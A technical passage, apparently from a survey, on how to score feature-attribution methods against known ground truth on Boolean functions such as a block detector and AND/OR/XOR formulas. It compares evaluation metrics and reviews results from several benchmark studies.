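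The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen position inside the true set ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it, with ties counting half. The sharp map ranks the true position higher in 14 of the 15 possible pairs, so its AUC is 0.93, even though one of its top three positions is wrong. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) treats the Jaccard index at the true k as more discriminating than AUC and reports AUC mainly for comparison with earlier work.

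### Measuring how much relevance falls inside

A rank measure doesn't capture the flat map's main weakness, which is that half its relevance lies outside the block. Adding up the scores inside the true set and dividing by the total accounts for this. The sharp map then gets 0.90 and the flat map 0.50, which reverses their order. In its catalogue of evaluation methods, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence describes such sums as particularly common.

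This rule rewards concentration, even on too few positions. A map that put all its relevance on position 2 would get a perfect 1, although that bit alone does not guarantee the function's output. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this with attribution coverage, which counts how many of the true elements receive about an equal share of the relevance. The sharp map would score lower on coverage because it gives position 4 only 0.05, compared with an equal share of 1/3.

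If the ground truth is itself graded, as with causal responsibility, the tester can compare two lists of numbers. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues replace top-k overlap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence because it also penalises errors in the sizes of the scores. Let p be the map and g the ground truth, both nonnegative and scaled to add up to 1, and let mᵢ = (pᵢ + gᵢ)/2 be their average. Then

JSD(p, g) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ gᵢ log₂(gᵢ/mᵢ),

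where a term counts as 0 if its pᵢ or gᵢ is 0. The result is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no position in common. Comparing each list with the average means that a zero in one of them never causes a division by zero. The ground truth for A is 1/3 at each block position, which gives 0.14 for the sharp map and 0.31 for the flat one.

On B, 01111000, the responsibilities ½, 1, 1, ½ become 1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 when scaled to sum to 1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros returns exactly these scores on the window network, so its divergence is 0. The exact Shapley values with absent bits set to 0 have a divergence of 0.027, entirely because Shapley values and responsibility are defined differently.

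The scaling also discards information. At (1, 1), the responsibilities are 1 and 1 for AND and ½ and ½ for OR, but scaling makes both pairs ½ and ½. A score based on the scaled values therefore cannot show whether a method distinguishes two necessary inputs from two that can substitute for each other, and that distinction was one of the attractions of responsibility.

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) score a map by its Pearson correlation with the exact Shapley values. They recommend this score for methods explicitly designed to approximate those values. Adding a constant to every value in a map leaves the correlation unchanged, so the flat map's background does not lower its score. With absent bits set to 0, the correlation on A is 0.97 for the flat map and 0.77 for the sharp one. The two rules for graded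 ground truth therefore give opposite rankings of the maps.

### The relevance-ordering curve

Macdonald and colleagues score a relevance map without comparing it to a known correct answer. They fix input positions in order from most to least relevant, randomise the rest, and record how quickly the distortion drops as they fix more positions. For image classifiers, they estimate the distortion from random samples, using 512 per digit image. For eight-bit inputs, we can calculate it exactly by going through every possible way to fill the randomised positions.

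| Positions fixed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp map (order 2, 3, 7, 4) | 0.291 | 0.238 | 0.102 | 0.078 | 0 |
| Flat map (order 3, 2, 4) | 0.291 | 0.207 | 0.102 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the distortion over sizes 1 to d − 1 reduces the curve to one number, 0.060 for the sharp map and 0.044 for the flat one. The ordering variant of RDE minimises this average. Macdonald and colleagues use only the order because they think a single relevance value often means little by itself.

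The curve depends on the fill-in distribution. If the free bits were set to 0 instead of drawn at random, the distortion for A would stay at ½ until the block was complete, so partial blocks would get no credit. Uniform filling also gives some correct answers slightly different scores. On B, the order 3, 2, 4 averages 0.044 and the order 3, 4, 5 averages 0.045, although both sets guarantee the output.

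### Chance on a short string

A precision of 2/3 is less impressive than it sounds, because a random ranking of only eight positions already averages 3/8. The last column of the table shows each measure's average over all orderings of the positions, except for the divergence, where it shows the result for eight equal scores.

| Rule | Sharp map | Flat map | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact top-3 overlap | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |
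| Precision and recall at 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Jaccard index at 3 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Average precision | 0.92 | 1 | 0.53 |
| AUC | 0.93 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Share of relevance inside | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Correlation | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Average distortion (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.044 | 0.221 |

The formula (score − chance)/(best possible score − chance) corrects for chance and lowers the sharp map's precision from 0.67 to 0.47. The correction has to use each input's own chance level, because that level changes with the size of the true set. For D, where the answer has two positions, random precision is 1/4. For a block of five in a string of 100 bits, it is 1/20, so uncorrected scores for different string lengths are not comparable.

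Random scores are also a fairly weak baseline. Agarwal and colleagues include random explanations in their comparison and warn that trivial baselines can recover the ground truth of some existing benchmarks. A map that copies the input is a stronger baseline for the block detector. On A, it gives 1 to positions 2, 3, 4 and 7, which yields an AUC of 0.90 and puts 0.75 of the relevance inside the block. On D, a map that marks the zeros is perfect because D has only two zeros. A method that scores no higher than these maps may provide no information about the network.

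### An input that cannot matter

The flat map would look much better if we knew that 0.10 meant "irrelevant". Most scoring rules treat zero as irrelevant. Schwenke and Atzmueller instead add inputs that never affect the output and use those inputs' scores as the reference level.

For the block detector, a tester could append bits 9 and 10 and train a network on all 1,024 strings to ignore them. If the flat map also gives each of these bits 0.10, subtracting that level leaves 0.07, 0.08 and 0.05 at the three block positions and 0 elsewhere. The map's share of relevance inside the block rises from 0.50 to 1. Position 7 of A would not serve as a reference, because the network must use it on other strings. A hand-built network would be less informative here too, since it can give the extra bits weights of zero, and most methods would then return exactly 0 for those bits.

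Schwenke and Atzmueller derive two error rates from the reference. "Needed information below baseline" is the percentage of inputs for which some member of a smallest sufficient set scores below the highest reference input. "General information below baseline" is the percentage of all class-relevant features that fall below that level, including redundant ones. ("Baseline" here means the irrelevant inputs, not the starting point of integrated gradients.)

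Both rates count only omissions. A map that scored all eight real bits of A above the two reference bits would pass without singling out the block, so a tester also needs to measure precision. The number of reference bits also affects the result. A random ranking puts all three block positions above a single reference bit one time in four, but above two reference bits only one time in ten.

The same idea applies to existing data. In the XOR file from the University of Würzburg, only the first two of the 12 features determine the label, so the other ten can all serve as references.

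### When several answers are correct

Suppose a method correctly ranks positions 3, 4 and 5 highest on B. A benchmark that stores only {2, 3, 4} gives this map 0 for exact overlap, 2/3 for precision and 0.5 for the Jaccard index. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) describes the same fault in common image metrics, which penalise a mask for capturing only one of several valid explanations.

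Agarwal and colleagues fix this by computing the Jaccard index against every valid explanation and keeping the highest value. They need the method for molecules, where either of two chemical groups attached to a carbon ring can justify the label "mutagenic". On B, the map then scores 1 because it matches {3, 4, 5}.

Merging the answers into {2, 3, 4, 5} would work less well. A map with positions 2, 3 and 5 ranked highest would have perfect precision against the merged set, even though those bits do not guarantee a block. The best-match rule gives this map a score of 2/3.

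A tester can score exact overlap on a Boolean function without a list of correct answers. If k is the size of the smallest sufficient set, the top k positions are a correct answer exactly when they are sufficient, which the tester can check directly.

Even with best matching, integrated gradients can never get full marks on B under the share-of-relevance rule, because it divides its relevance between both answers and each contains only 5/6 of the total. Accepting more answers also makes guessing easier. On B, the chance that a random ranking achieves exact overlap doubles from 1/56 to 1/28, and random precision rises from 0.38 to 0.46. For the string of eight ones, which has six correct answers, a random ranking achieves exact overlap 11% of the time.

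### Ties and negative scores

The plain gradient gives every position of A a score of 0. If the software breaks ties from left to right, its top three are positions 1, 2 and 3, and this all-zero map gets the same precision as the sharp map. On 11100000 its precision would be perfect. Macdonald and colleagues break ties at random, and for short strings one can average over all possible orders instead. The share of relevance, the divergence and the correlation are undefined for an all-zero map. Leaving such inputs out would favour methods that return all-zero maps on difficult inputs, so it is safer to give them the chance score.

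Negative scores are harder to handle because they can mean different things. Schwenke and Atzmueller compare three treatments: leaving the scores unchanged, setting negative ones to 0, and taking absolute values. This choice strongly affects the results for the exact Shapley values with random filling, for the output "contains a block". The correct answers are {2, 3, 4} or {3, 4, 5} for B and {3, 6} for D.

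| Treatment | Top three on B | Top two on D |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as they are | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Negative scores set to 0 | 3, 4, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Absolute values | 3, 4, 6 | 3, 6 |
| Signs reversed if the output is 0 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 6 |

Reversing the signs for negative decisions means that a positive score always supports the network's decision. This reversal is right on both strings, unlike any of the three treatments. Bastings and colleagues similarly reverse the rankings that some methods produce. *AttributionLab* instead scores maps against separate ground truths for positive and negative evidence, although some methods cannot return negative scores.

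AUC works with signed maps, but *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the share of relevance requires positive scores. On B, the signed Shapley values at positions 3, 4 and 5 add up to 0.692, while the total over the eight positions is 0.582, so the "share" inside the set would be 119%. The share falls to 90% if negative scores are set to 0, and to 72% if absolute values are used instead.

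Some testers choose the treatment that suits each method best. Schwenke and Atzmueller choose it using the error rate for needed information. CLEVR-XAI tries ten ways of combining an image's colour channels and reports the best one for each method and metric. This keeps a method from losing because of an unsuitable convention, but a method with more variants has more chances to do well by luck. Choosing the treatment on one set of strings and scoring the method on another would avoid that.

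### Averaging over inputs

The block detector returns 1 for 107 strings and 0 for 149. A method that explained every 1 correctly and every 0 incorrectly would average 42% over all strings, but 50% if the two classes counted equally. Schwenke and Atzmueller report both kinds of average. Readers couldn't tell from either one that the method was always right on one class and always wrong on the other, so the two classes need separate results.

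An average can also hide how much a score varies between inputs. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability measures from psychological testing to metrics for relevance maps of images. They found that the metrics can be statistically unreliable, which makes rankings based on them untrustworthy. A Boolean benchmark can remove sampling error by testing every input string, but retraining the network may still change the scores.

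### What a report of such a test must state

- The definition of the ground truth, and whether any of several equally good answers counts as correct.
- The scoring rule with all its settings: k or the cut-off, the scaling of the map, and the fill-in distribution if the rule uses one.
- The treatment of ties, negative scores and all-zero maps, and whether the tester chose it before seeing the results.
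- The scores of a random ranking and of a copy of the input on the same strings.
- The number of irrelevant reference inputs, if there are any.
- Separate results for positive and negative decisions, with the number of strings in each class and the variation between trained networks.

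## What the Boolean tests have found

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists 13 studies, published between 2013 and 2022, that test attribution methods on randomly drawn features labeled by a noise-free function. The tests with logical formulas are the easiest to compare, because several groups have tried overlapping sets of methods on the same few gates. Their results agree less than one might expect for such simple functions.

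In 2020, Macdonald avoided training by expressing a Boolean function with known prime implicants as a neural network, and then examined which relevance maps highlight those implicants. Macdonald's doctoral thesis, *The Reliability of Deep Learning for Signal and Image Processing* (2022), reports that Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE) identifies relevant inputs better than earlier methods. The thesis makes this comparison within the rate-distortion framework, which favours RDE because RDE minimises distortion. When Macdonald and colleagues compared RDE with seven other methods in 2019, its distortion fell fastest on 50 handwritten digits. On 50 colour photographs, its distortion fell fastest only while few pixels were fixed, and was not always the lowest.

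The other groups trained their networks and published results gate by gate.

### Hand-written formulas

*Evaluation of Post-hoc XAI Approaches Through Synthetic Tabular Data* tested eight methods on networks that had learned simple formulas with 100% accuracy. It concludes that the methods often fail to explain even basic relationships. According to Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues, most of them were perfect on the linear formula, and the failures began with nonlinear operators such as XOR. (A linear formula here is roughly one that a weighted sum with a cut-off can compute, as it can for AND and OR.)

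In 2025, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues repeated the test with five methods from the Captum library and their own tool, B-ReX. Each network had 12 inputs and six layers of 20 ReLU units. The researchers ran every method on all 4,096 possible input strings. The table shows the share of strings on which each method's highest-ranked inputs were exactly the relevant ones.

| Method | AND | OR | XOR | (x₁ XOR x₂) AND (x₃ XOR x₄) |
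|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 99% | 99% | 100% | 64% |
| DeepLIFT | 96% | 81% | 83% | 73% |
| Shapley values | 88% | 88% | 69% | 54% |
| Plain gradient | 84% | 74% | 68% | 77% |
| Gradient times input | 14% | 64% | 20% | 31% |
| KernelSHAP | 7% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The repeated tests confirmed that XOR is hard for attribution methods, but did not confirm that the linear formulas are easy. None of the six methods was perfect on AND or OR, and two were usually wrong on AND.

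KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model, did little better than guessing. On the XOR formula, the correct answer is always the same two of the 12 inputs. A random ranking would find them 1.5% of the time (1 in 66), and KernelSHAP found them 2.4% of the time. The likely reason is that the experiment kept Captum's default settings, under which KernelSHAP tries only a few dozen of the 4,096 combinations of present and absent inputs. A user who kept the defaults would get equally poor maps, but the result is not evidence against Shapley values as a definition of attribution.

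The Shapley row shows a success rate of 69%. With random filling, the exact Shapley values for a two-input XOR are both +¼ or both −¼ for the two inputs and 0 for the other ten, so a tester who ignored the signs would find the right pair every time. The 31% of failures must come from something else, such as sampling error, the baseline, the treatment of signs or the network's graded output.

The plain gradient did surprisingly well, given that it is zero on every string for the hand-built block detector. That network saturates exactly at its cap, but a trained network can get every string right without its output becoming completely flat. The gradient came first on the AND of two XORs, ahead of B-ReX.

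### Formulas that grow

A second experiment used two chains of gates with between 3 and 10 variables. The monotonic chain alternates AND and OR:

((x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃) AND x₄ …

The non-monotonic chain alternates XOR and AND:

((x₁ XOR x₂) AND x₃) XOR x₄ …

With ten variables, Captum's Shapley values gave exactly the right set on 48.6% of strings for the monotonic chain and 15% for the non-monotonic one. B-ReX did so on 66.4% and 38.4%, respectively.

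Each variable added to the non-monotonic chain also changes its outermost gate. When this gate is taken into account, the full results do not appear to show the decline in accuracy with formula length that the 15% alone might suggest.

| Variables | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost gate | AND | XOR | AND | XOR | AND | XOR | AND | XOR |
| B-ReX | 75% | 78% | 58% | 40% | 34% | 37% | 43% | 38% |
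| Shapley values | 40% | 27% | 30% | 15% | 26% | 16% | 32% | 15% |
| Plain gradient | 23% | 24% | 37% | 27% | 33% | 26% | 40% | 24% |

The Shapley values did better with nine variables than with four. From five variables on, most of the variation in their row follows the last gate rather than the formula's length. With AND as the last gate, the last variable alone is the correct answer whenever it is False and the rest of the formula is True, so a method only has to rank that one input first. With XOR, both sides of the gate always matter, so the correct set is larger and exact agreement is harder to reach.

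The monotonic chain has the same problem. Gradient times input was right on 33% to 49% of strings when the outermost gate was OR, and on 1% to 9% when it was AND. Comparing formulas of three variables with formulas of ten therefore changes the type of formula as well as its size. B-ReX does show a real loss of accuracy between the shortest formulas and those with six variables, but little further loss after that.

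### Random formulas and a home advantage

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues also generated random formulas to avoid depending on a few hand-picked ones. They drew ten formulas for each size from 3 to 10 variables. The monotonic family used only AND and OR, while the non-monotonic family also used NOT and XOR. They scored the maps by their Jensen-Shannon divergence from causal responsibility, where lower is better.

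| Method | Monotonic, 3 variables | Monotonic, 10 variables | Non-monotonic, 3 variables | Non-monotonic, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| Plain gradient | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
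| Gradient times input | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.342 |

B-ReX has the lowest divergence at every size in both families, including 0.072 ± 0.012 for ten non-monotonic variables. But it is the only method here designed to estimate causal responsibility.

One round of B-ReX on input B, 01111000, shows how closely the two correspond. The tool divides the positions into blocks, for example {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, and hides whole blocks by setting their bits to a third value, "Unassigned". It then computes the output using three-valued logic. False AND Unassigned is False, because AND is False whenever either input is False, while True AND Unassigned is Unassigned.

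- Hiding {3, 4} leaves no complete run of three ones, so the output changes to Unassigned. This block gets a responsibility of 1.
- Hiding {1, 2} changes nothing, because positions 3 to 5 still form a run. If {5, 6} is already hidden, however, hiding {1, 2} does change the output. One other block had to go first, so {1, 2} gets 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to {5, 6}.
- Hiding {7, 8} never makes a difference, so this block gets 0.

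B-ReX then splits the blocks with nonzero scores and repeats the procedure inside them. The scores 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 0 already resemble the exact responsibilities, which are 1/2 for positions 2 and 5 and 1 for positions 3 and 4. B-ReX runs the model many times, so it is slower than a gradient method, which needs only a backward pass.

Shapley values can diverge from responsibilities even when both are calculated exactly, because the two are defined differently. For example, one can calculate the exact Shapley values with random filling for all eight inputs of the monotonic formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ and compare them with the exact responsibilities. The average divergence is 0.085 if the tester takes absolute values, but 0.023 if the tester reverses the signs for negative decisions and then sets negative scores to 0.

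Captum's Shapley values had a divergence of 0.094 on random monotonic formulas of this size. Most of that divergence may not be error, depending on how the experiment handled negative scores. Taking the absolute value of a score makes an input that counts against the decision appear to support it, although its responsibility is 0. The larger divergences at ten variables are harder to explain this way without repeating the calculation, and sampling error probably contributes more to them.

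Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT came second and third in most columns without any such advantage from the definition. They also come closer to B-ReX on the harder formulas. The divergence of integrated gradients is more than three times that of B-ReX with three non-monotonic variables, but about one and a half times with ten.

### Gates next to inputs that cannot matter

Schwenke and Atzmueller introduced a family of logical datasets called ANDOR in *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024). In January 2025 they extended the study from 9 datasets to 21 and from 12 attribution methods to 14.

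An ANDOR formula has two layers. In the first layer, AND, OR and XOR gates each read their own inputs, and in the second, a single top gate combines their results. With two inputs per gate and AND at the top, for example, the formula is

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) AND (x₅ XOR x₆).

Further inputs never affect the output and serve as the reference level for irrelevance. The 21 datasets combine three possible top gates with seven settings:

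- one gate of each kind with two binary inputs, with two inputs that can take four values, or with three binary inputs;
- two AND gates, two OR gates or two XOR gates;
- the top gate alone, with four inputs.

In ANDOR, XOR returns 1 if exactly one input is 1. With two inputs, this is the usual XOR. With four inputs, two ones are enough to settle the output at 0, so the smallest sufficient set may have only two members. If XOR instead returned 1 whenever the number of ones was odd, the set would always need all four inputs. The results for larger XOR gates therefore concern a somewhat easier function than the odd-or-even version of XOR.

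The networks were two-layer transformers and small convolutional networks, the usual type for images. About 75% of them reached 100% accuracy, and the main results use only those that also classified every held-out string correctly. Including those retrained for checks, the study used 404,880 networks.

The 14 methods include several not mentioned so far. Attention uses a transformer's attention weights as its scores, and LRP-Rollout combines those weights across layers. GradCAM, GradCAM++ and Guided GradCAM use the activations and gradients of an internal layer. Feature permutation shuffles one input's values among the strings and records the change in the output. SHAP-IQ estimates Shapley-style scores for both single inputs and combinations of inputs.

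The table shows ten of the methods. The first column of numbers is the share of strings on which at least one necessary input scored below the highest reference input. The last two columns concern a retraining check.

| Method | Necessary input missed | Retrained accuracy above logic (points) | The same, allowing for informed guesses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 25% | 22 | 14 |
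| Guided GradCAM | 27% | 41 | 15 |
| DeepLIFT | 27% | 36 | 17 |
| LRP-Rollout | 29% | 27 | 13 |
| Feature permutation | 32% | 40 | 4 |
| Attention | 35% | 29 | 13 |
| KernelSHAP | 40% | 39 | 17 |
| SHAP-IQ | 45% | 37 | 20 |
| GradCAM | 49% | 52 | 21 |
| GradCAM++ | 53% | 54 | 20 |

Even the best method missed a necessary input on a quarter of the strings. This is a serious failure because, to pass the test, a method only has to rank the inputs the decision depends on above those that have no influence on the correct answer. Its scores don't have to be in the correct proportions.

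Many methods did worse when all of a gate's inputs were necessary (a true AND or a false OR) than when one was enough (a false AND or a true OR). Schwenke and Atzmueller suggest that redundant information is easier to capture because there is more of it. Chance also produces part of this pattern. If a gate and the reference each have two inputs, a random ranking puts both gate inputs above both reference inputs one time in six, but it puts at least one gate input above both reference inputs half the time. GradCAM and GradCAM++ had particular trouble with redundant inputs, even though chance favors those cases.

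To explain why a method gives relevance to an input that the correct rule ignores, Schwenke and Atzmueller point to the network's graded score, which can react slightly to the reference inputs even if the rounded output is always right. Given the results from 2020, they had expected methods like SHAP to capture the linear datasets fully, and they suspect this did not happen because the networks differed.

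The training data may be part of the reason irrelevant inputs receive importance. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, also assigned fairly high importance to these inputs on the smaller datasets, and the cause is unknown.

### Rankings by gate type

Schwenke and Atzmueller ranked 14 methods on four properties and averaged each method's ranks to get an overall ranking. The properties were whether the method captures the necessary inputs, how far the retrained accuracy exceeds what logic permits, whether information leaks into other inputs, and how well the scores distinguish the classes across the whole dataset. The middle rank is 7.5.

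| Gates in the formula | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | Integrated gradients (4.5) | SHAP-IQ (5.8) | LRP-Transformer CLS (10.9) |
| OR only | LRP-Rollout (3.8) | Integrated gradients (5.1) | GradCAM++ (9.9) |
| XOR only | Feature permutation (3.5) | Integrated gradients (4.8) | GradCAM++ (10.1) |
| AND and OR | Integrated gradients (2.4) | KernelSHAP (3.9) | Classic LRP (11.8) |
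| AND and XOR | Attention (3.8) | DeepLIFT (5.1) | SHAP-IQ (10.6) |
| OR and XOR | Attention (5.1) | LRP-Rollout (5.2) | LRP-Transformer CLS (10.5) |
| All three | Attention (3.4) | LRP-Rollout (5.6) | LRP-Transformer CLS (11.1) |

(LRP-Transformer CLS is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that collects the relevance at one extra input position.)

Integrated gradients has the best average over the seven rows, followed by Attention and LRP-Rollout. But no method ranks first in every row, and rankings vary widely between rows. For example, KernelSHAP ranks second on formulas with AND and OR but 13th of 14 on those with all three gates.

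The averages also combine very different strengths. Attention missed a necessary input on 35% of strings and ranks high because of the other three properties, which are of little use to someone who wants to know which inputs a decision depended on. The ranks are also hard to compare because the study applied Attention and LRP-Rollout only to transformers, deconvolution only to convolutional networks, and integrated gradients to both. Part of the difference between ranks may therefore come from the architectures.

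### Scores that give away the class

The title of the 2024 study refers to a finding from the retraining check. For every string, Schwenke and Atzmueller masked all inputs that scored no higher than the highest-scoring reference input and trained a new network on the remaining inputs. They then compared its accuracy with the accuracy the truth table allows when only the unmasked bits are known.

The new networks scored higher than the visible bits logically allow, by between 22 and 54 percentage points on average, so they were using something other than those bits. If the relevance map simply marked the useful inputs, their scores should match the logical limit.

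The extra information can come from which bits a method marks. Suppose a method explains a two-input XOR by marking only the first bit when the output is 1 and only the second bit when the output is 0. The value of one bit alone gives no information about the output. But a network trained on strings with the unmarked bit masked can learn that a masked second bit means 1 and a masked first bit means 0, and so classify every string correctly without using the remaining bit's value. The order of the map's scores encodes the class, so a user who takes the scores to show which bit mattered will learn nothing true about the decision.

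Rong and colleagues found the same effect in the shapes of masked regions in photographs. ANDOR adds a comparison with how much a partly masked input should reveal, which can be calculated from the logic of a Boolean function but not for a photograph.

Guessing accounts for part of the excess. If one input of an AND is masked and the other is 1, the output is logically undetermined, but a network can still guess the likelier answer. Allowing for such guesses reduces the excess to between 4 and 21 points. On the simpler formulas the excess can disappear, although Schwenke and Atzmueller doubt that guessing is the explanation there, because they had balanced the classes in the training data. Feature permutation has the smallest remaining excess, so guessing could explain nearly all of its large original excess.

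Another check tested whether the reference inputs leaked information about the class. It counted the cases in which two masked strings matched on all the inputs that belong to gates but the new network still assigned them to different classes. Only the reference inputs could account for the difference. The average share of such cases ranged from 6% for KernelSHAP to 31% for classic layer-wise relevance propagation. Many methods showed no leak on simple formulas, but every method could leak on formulas with all three kinds of gate. Those formulas also have the largest datasets, so size may be responsible as well as complexity.

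A network can exploit any regular difference between the maps of the two classes, even a harmless one, so these results do not show that a method regularly swaps inputs as in the XOR example. On the block detector, a perfect method would mark three neighbouring positions for each sample with output 1 and at least two scattered positions for most samples with output 0, and a new network could learn to tell these patterns apart. The excess over logic therefore counts most against methods that also miss necessary inputs, such as GradCAM++.

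### Scores for pairs

Since XOR depends on inputs jointly, scores for pairs of inputs might work better than scores for single inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller tested this by turning relevance scores into a classifier. For each class, the single-input version averages the scores that each value receives at each position. To classify a new string, it adds up the averages for the string's own values and picks the class whose total is larger relative to the highest total possible for that class. The pair version does the same with every pair of positions. They measured success by how often the classifier agreed with the network.

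Pairs gave better agreement for all 14 methods:

| Method | Single inputs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 60% | 76% |
| GradCAM | 67% | 75% |
| LRP-Rollout | 68% | 70% |
| KernelSHAP | 51% | 67% |
| Integrated gradients | 50% | 63% |
| SHAP-IQ | 53% | 61% |

Integrated gradients is the best method at ranking the necessary inputs but is close to the bottom for single inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller infer that its scores are not comparable between strings, so a score of 5 may mean different things in two explanations.

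The gain from pairs is weaker evidence about the attribution methods than it seems. Only four of the 14 methods score pairs. For the other ten, including GradCAM and integrated gradients, the experiment copied the single scores into a square table, which adds no information about interactions. Their improvement must therefore come from the classifier, which can now take an average for each combination of two values.

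Two-input XOR shows this when every bit gets a score of 1, whatever the string. The single-input averages are the same for both classes, so the classifier does no better than chance. In the pair version, the combination (1, 1) never occurs in the class with output 1, and (0, 1) never occurs in the class with output 0. If empty entries count as 0, the classifier gets all four inputs right, even though the scores contain no information.

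SHAP-IQ, which estimates interactions, did worse with pairs than most of the methods whose single scores had merely been copied. The experiment supports the view that XOR needs more than one score per input, but it is weak evidence that existing interaction scores solve this problem. Attention may have ranked first because Schwenke and Atzmueller originally developed this classifier for attention scores. They acknowledge that the structure of an evaluation can favour similar methods.

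### Where the studies agree

The best-supported finding in this literature is that attribution methods fail on formulas with a handful of variables, even when the network makes no errors. All the studies with trained networks report this, using three different ground truths: the gate rule, information coverage and causal responsibility.

XOR is harder than AND and OR for most methods, but not all. In the random formulas, the plain gradient was slightly closer to the ground truth on the non-monotonic family at every size from 3 to 10 variables. This makes sense because flipping one input of an XOR always changes its output, and a gradient measures sensitivity to such changes. In an OR with two true inputs, flipping either one alone has no effect, so the gradient tends to miss both. Feature permutation also had its best rank on XOR.

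Integrated gradients did well by two unrelated standards. It missed the fewest necessary inputs in ANDOR, and it was among the three methods closest to causal responsibility at every size of random formula. DeepLIFT always did nearly as well. However, both studies averaged their results over many networks of a few types. In the tests on white-box LSTMs, integrated gradients could be almost perfect on one network and almost random on another that classifies every string as the first does.

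The results conflict most for KernelSHAP. It came second on ANDOR formulas with AND and OR, but performed at about the level of chance in the tests with 12 inputs. Those ANDOR formulas have only four inputs besides the reference ones, so a few dozen samples cover many of the possible input combinations. With more inputs, the same number of samples covers a smaller share, which would also fit KernelSHAP's fall to thirteenth place on the formulas with all three gates. If this is right, the two studies' results conflict only because of how much computation the method received.

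Results for AND and OR depend more on the choice of ground truth. Definitions of ground truth differ on an OR with two true inputs, so a method's score on such strings can change with the definition even if its maps do not. B-ReX's lead is most secure when responsibility is the standard. Under exact agreement, it scored below both DeepLIFT and the plain gradient on the AND of two XORs.

For two-input XOR, the definitions agree on which inputs matter. Both of the gate's inputs are decisive, both belong to the only minimal sufficient set, both have a responsibility of 1, and with random filling their Shapley values are equal in size. The other ten inputs are irrelevant by all these definitions. Yet DeepLIFT failed to rank the right pair first on 17% of strings, the Shapley software on 31% and the plain gradient on 32%.

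## Correlated inputs, images and the question of transfer

The Boolean tests treat the bits as independent and uniformly random, as they are when a tester runs a method on all 4,096 strings of 12 bits and counts each string once. Real inputs are rarely independent. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and a person's income is correlated with their postcode. Correlation changes which explanations are correct, because one input can then substitute for another.

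### A filler that restores the evidence

Suppose the block detector receives only strings made of copied pairs, so that positions 1 and 2 are always equal, and so are 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. Four coin tosses determine the string, so only 16 of the 256 possible strings occur. A string contains three ones in a row exactly when two neighbouring pairs are both 11, which happens in 8 of the 16.

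For the string 00111100, if the free bits are independent coin tosses, the smallest sufficient sets are {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, as for any run of four. If the tester instead draws the free bits from the data, holding position 3 at 1 forces position 4 to be 1, and holding position 6 at 1 forces position 5 to be 1. The set {3, 6} therefore guarantees the output, even though it contains neither position 4 nor position 5. The detector needs both, since changing either one to 0 destroys the block, but drawing from the data restores these bits that the tester meant to hide. With independent filling, {3, 6} preserves the output in only 43 of 64 cases, or about 67%.

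A different network shows the problem more clearly. It reads only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, and returns 1 if two consecutive readings are 1. It is right on all 16 strings that occur. If the other positions are filled from the data, fixing positions 4 and 6 guarantees the network's output for 00111100, although it never reads either position. If they are filled independently, fixing positions 4 and 6 leaves the probability of a 1 at ½.

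Insisting on certainty does not help, because the guarantee could cover all 256 strings or only the 16 that occur, and the answer differs.

Shapley values have the same ambiguity. Suppose a model returns x₁, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. At the input (1, 1), if missing bits are filled in independently of the known ones, x₁ gets the full rise from ½ to 1 and x₂ gets nothing. If they are filled in from the data to match the known bits, either bit alone determines the output, so each gets ¼.

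### True to the model or true to the data

Liu and colleagues use terms from earlier work, calling independent filling "true to the model" and filling from the data "true to the data". They recommend independent filling to explain why a model refused someone a loan, because filling from the data spreads credit over correlated features, including ones the model does not use. They recommend filling from the data to find which RNA sequences affect the response to a drug, where the model is only a means of learning about biology.

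Macdonald and colleagues lean towards the first option. Researchers have used uniform noise, constant values, Gaussian noise and small changes around the input as fillers. For their Rate-Distortion Explanations, Macdonald and colleagues chose Gaussian noise with parameters estimated from the training data. They warn that a filler adapted more closely to the data can make it harder to uncover a classifier's reasoning, as the copied pairs illustrate.

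The objection to independent filling is that it tests the network on inputs that never occur in the real data. The string 00101100, for example, breaks the pairing rule. The block detector returns 0 for it and the network that reads every other position returns 1, though both are correct on all the real data. If a network is trained only on the 16 strings, they don't determine its output for 00101100, and a map that depends on such outputs describes behaviour no user will see. Sundararajan and colleagues raised much the same objection to deletion tests on photographs.

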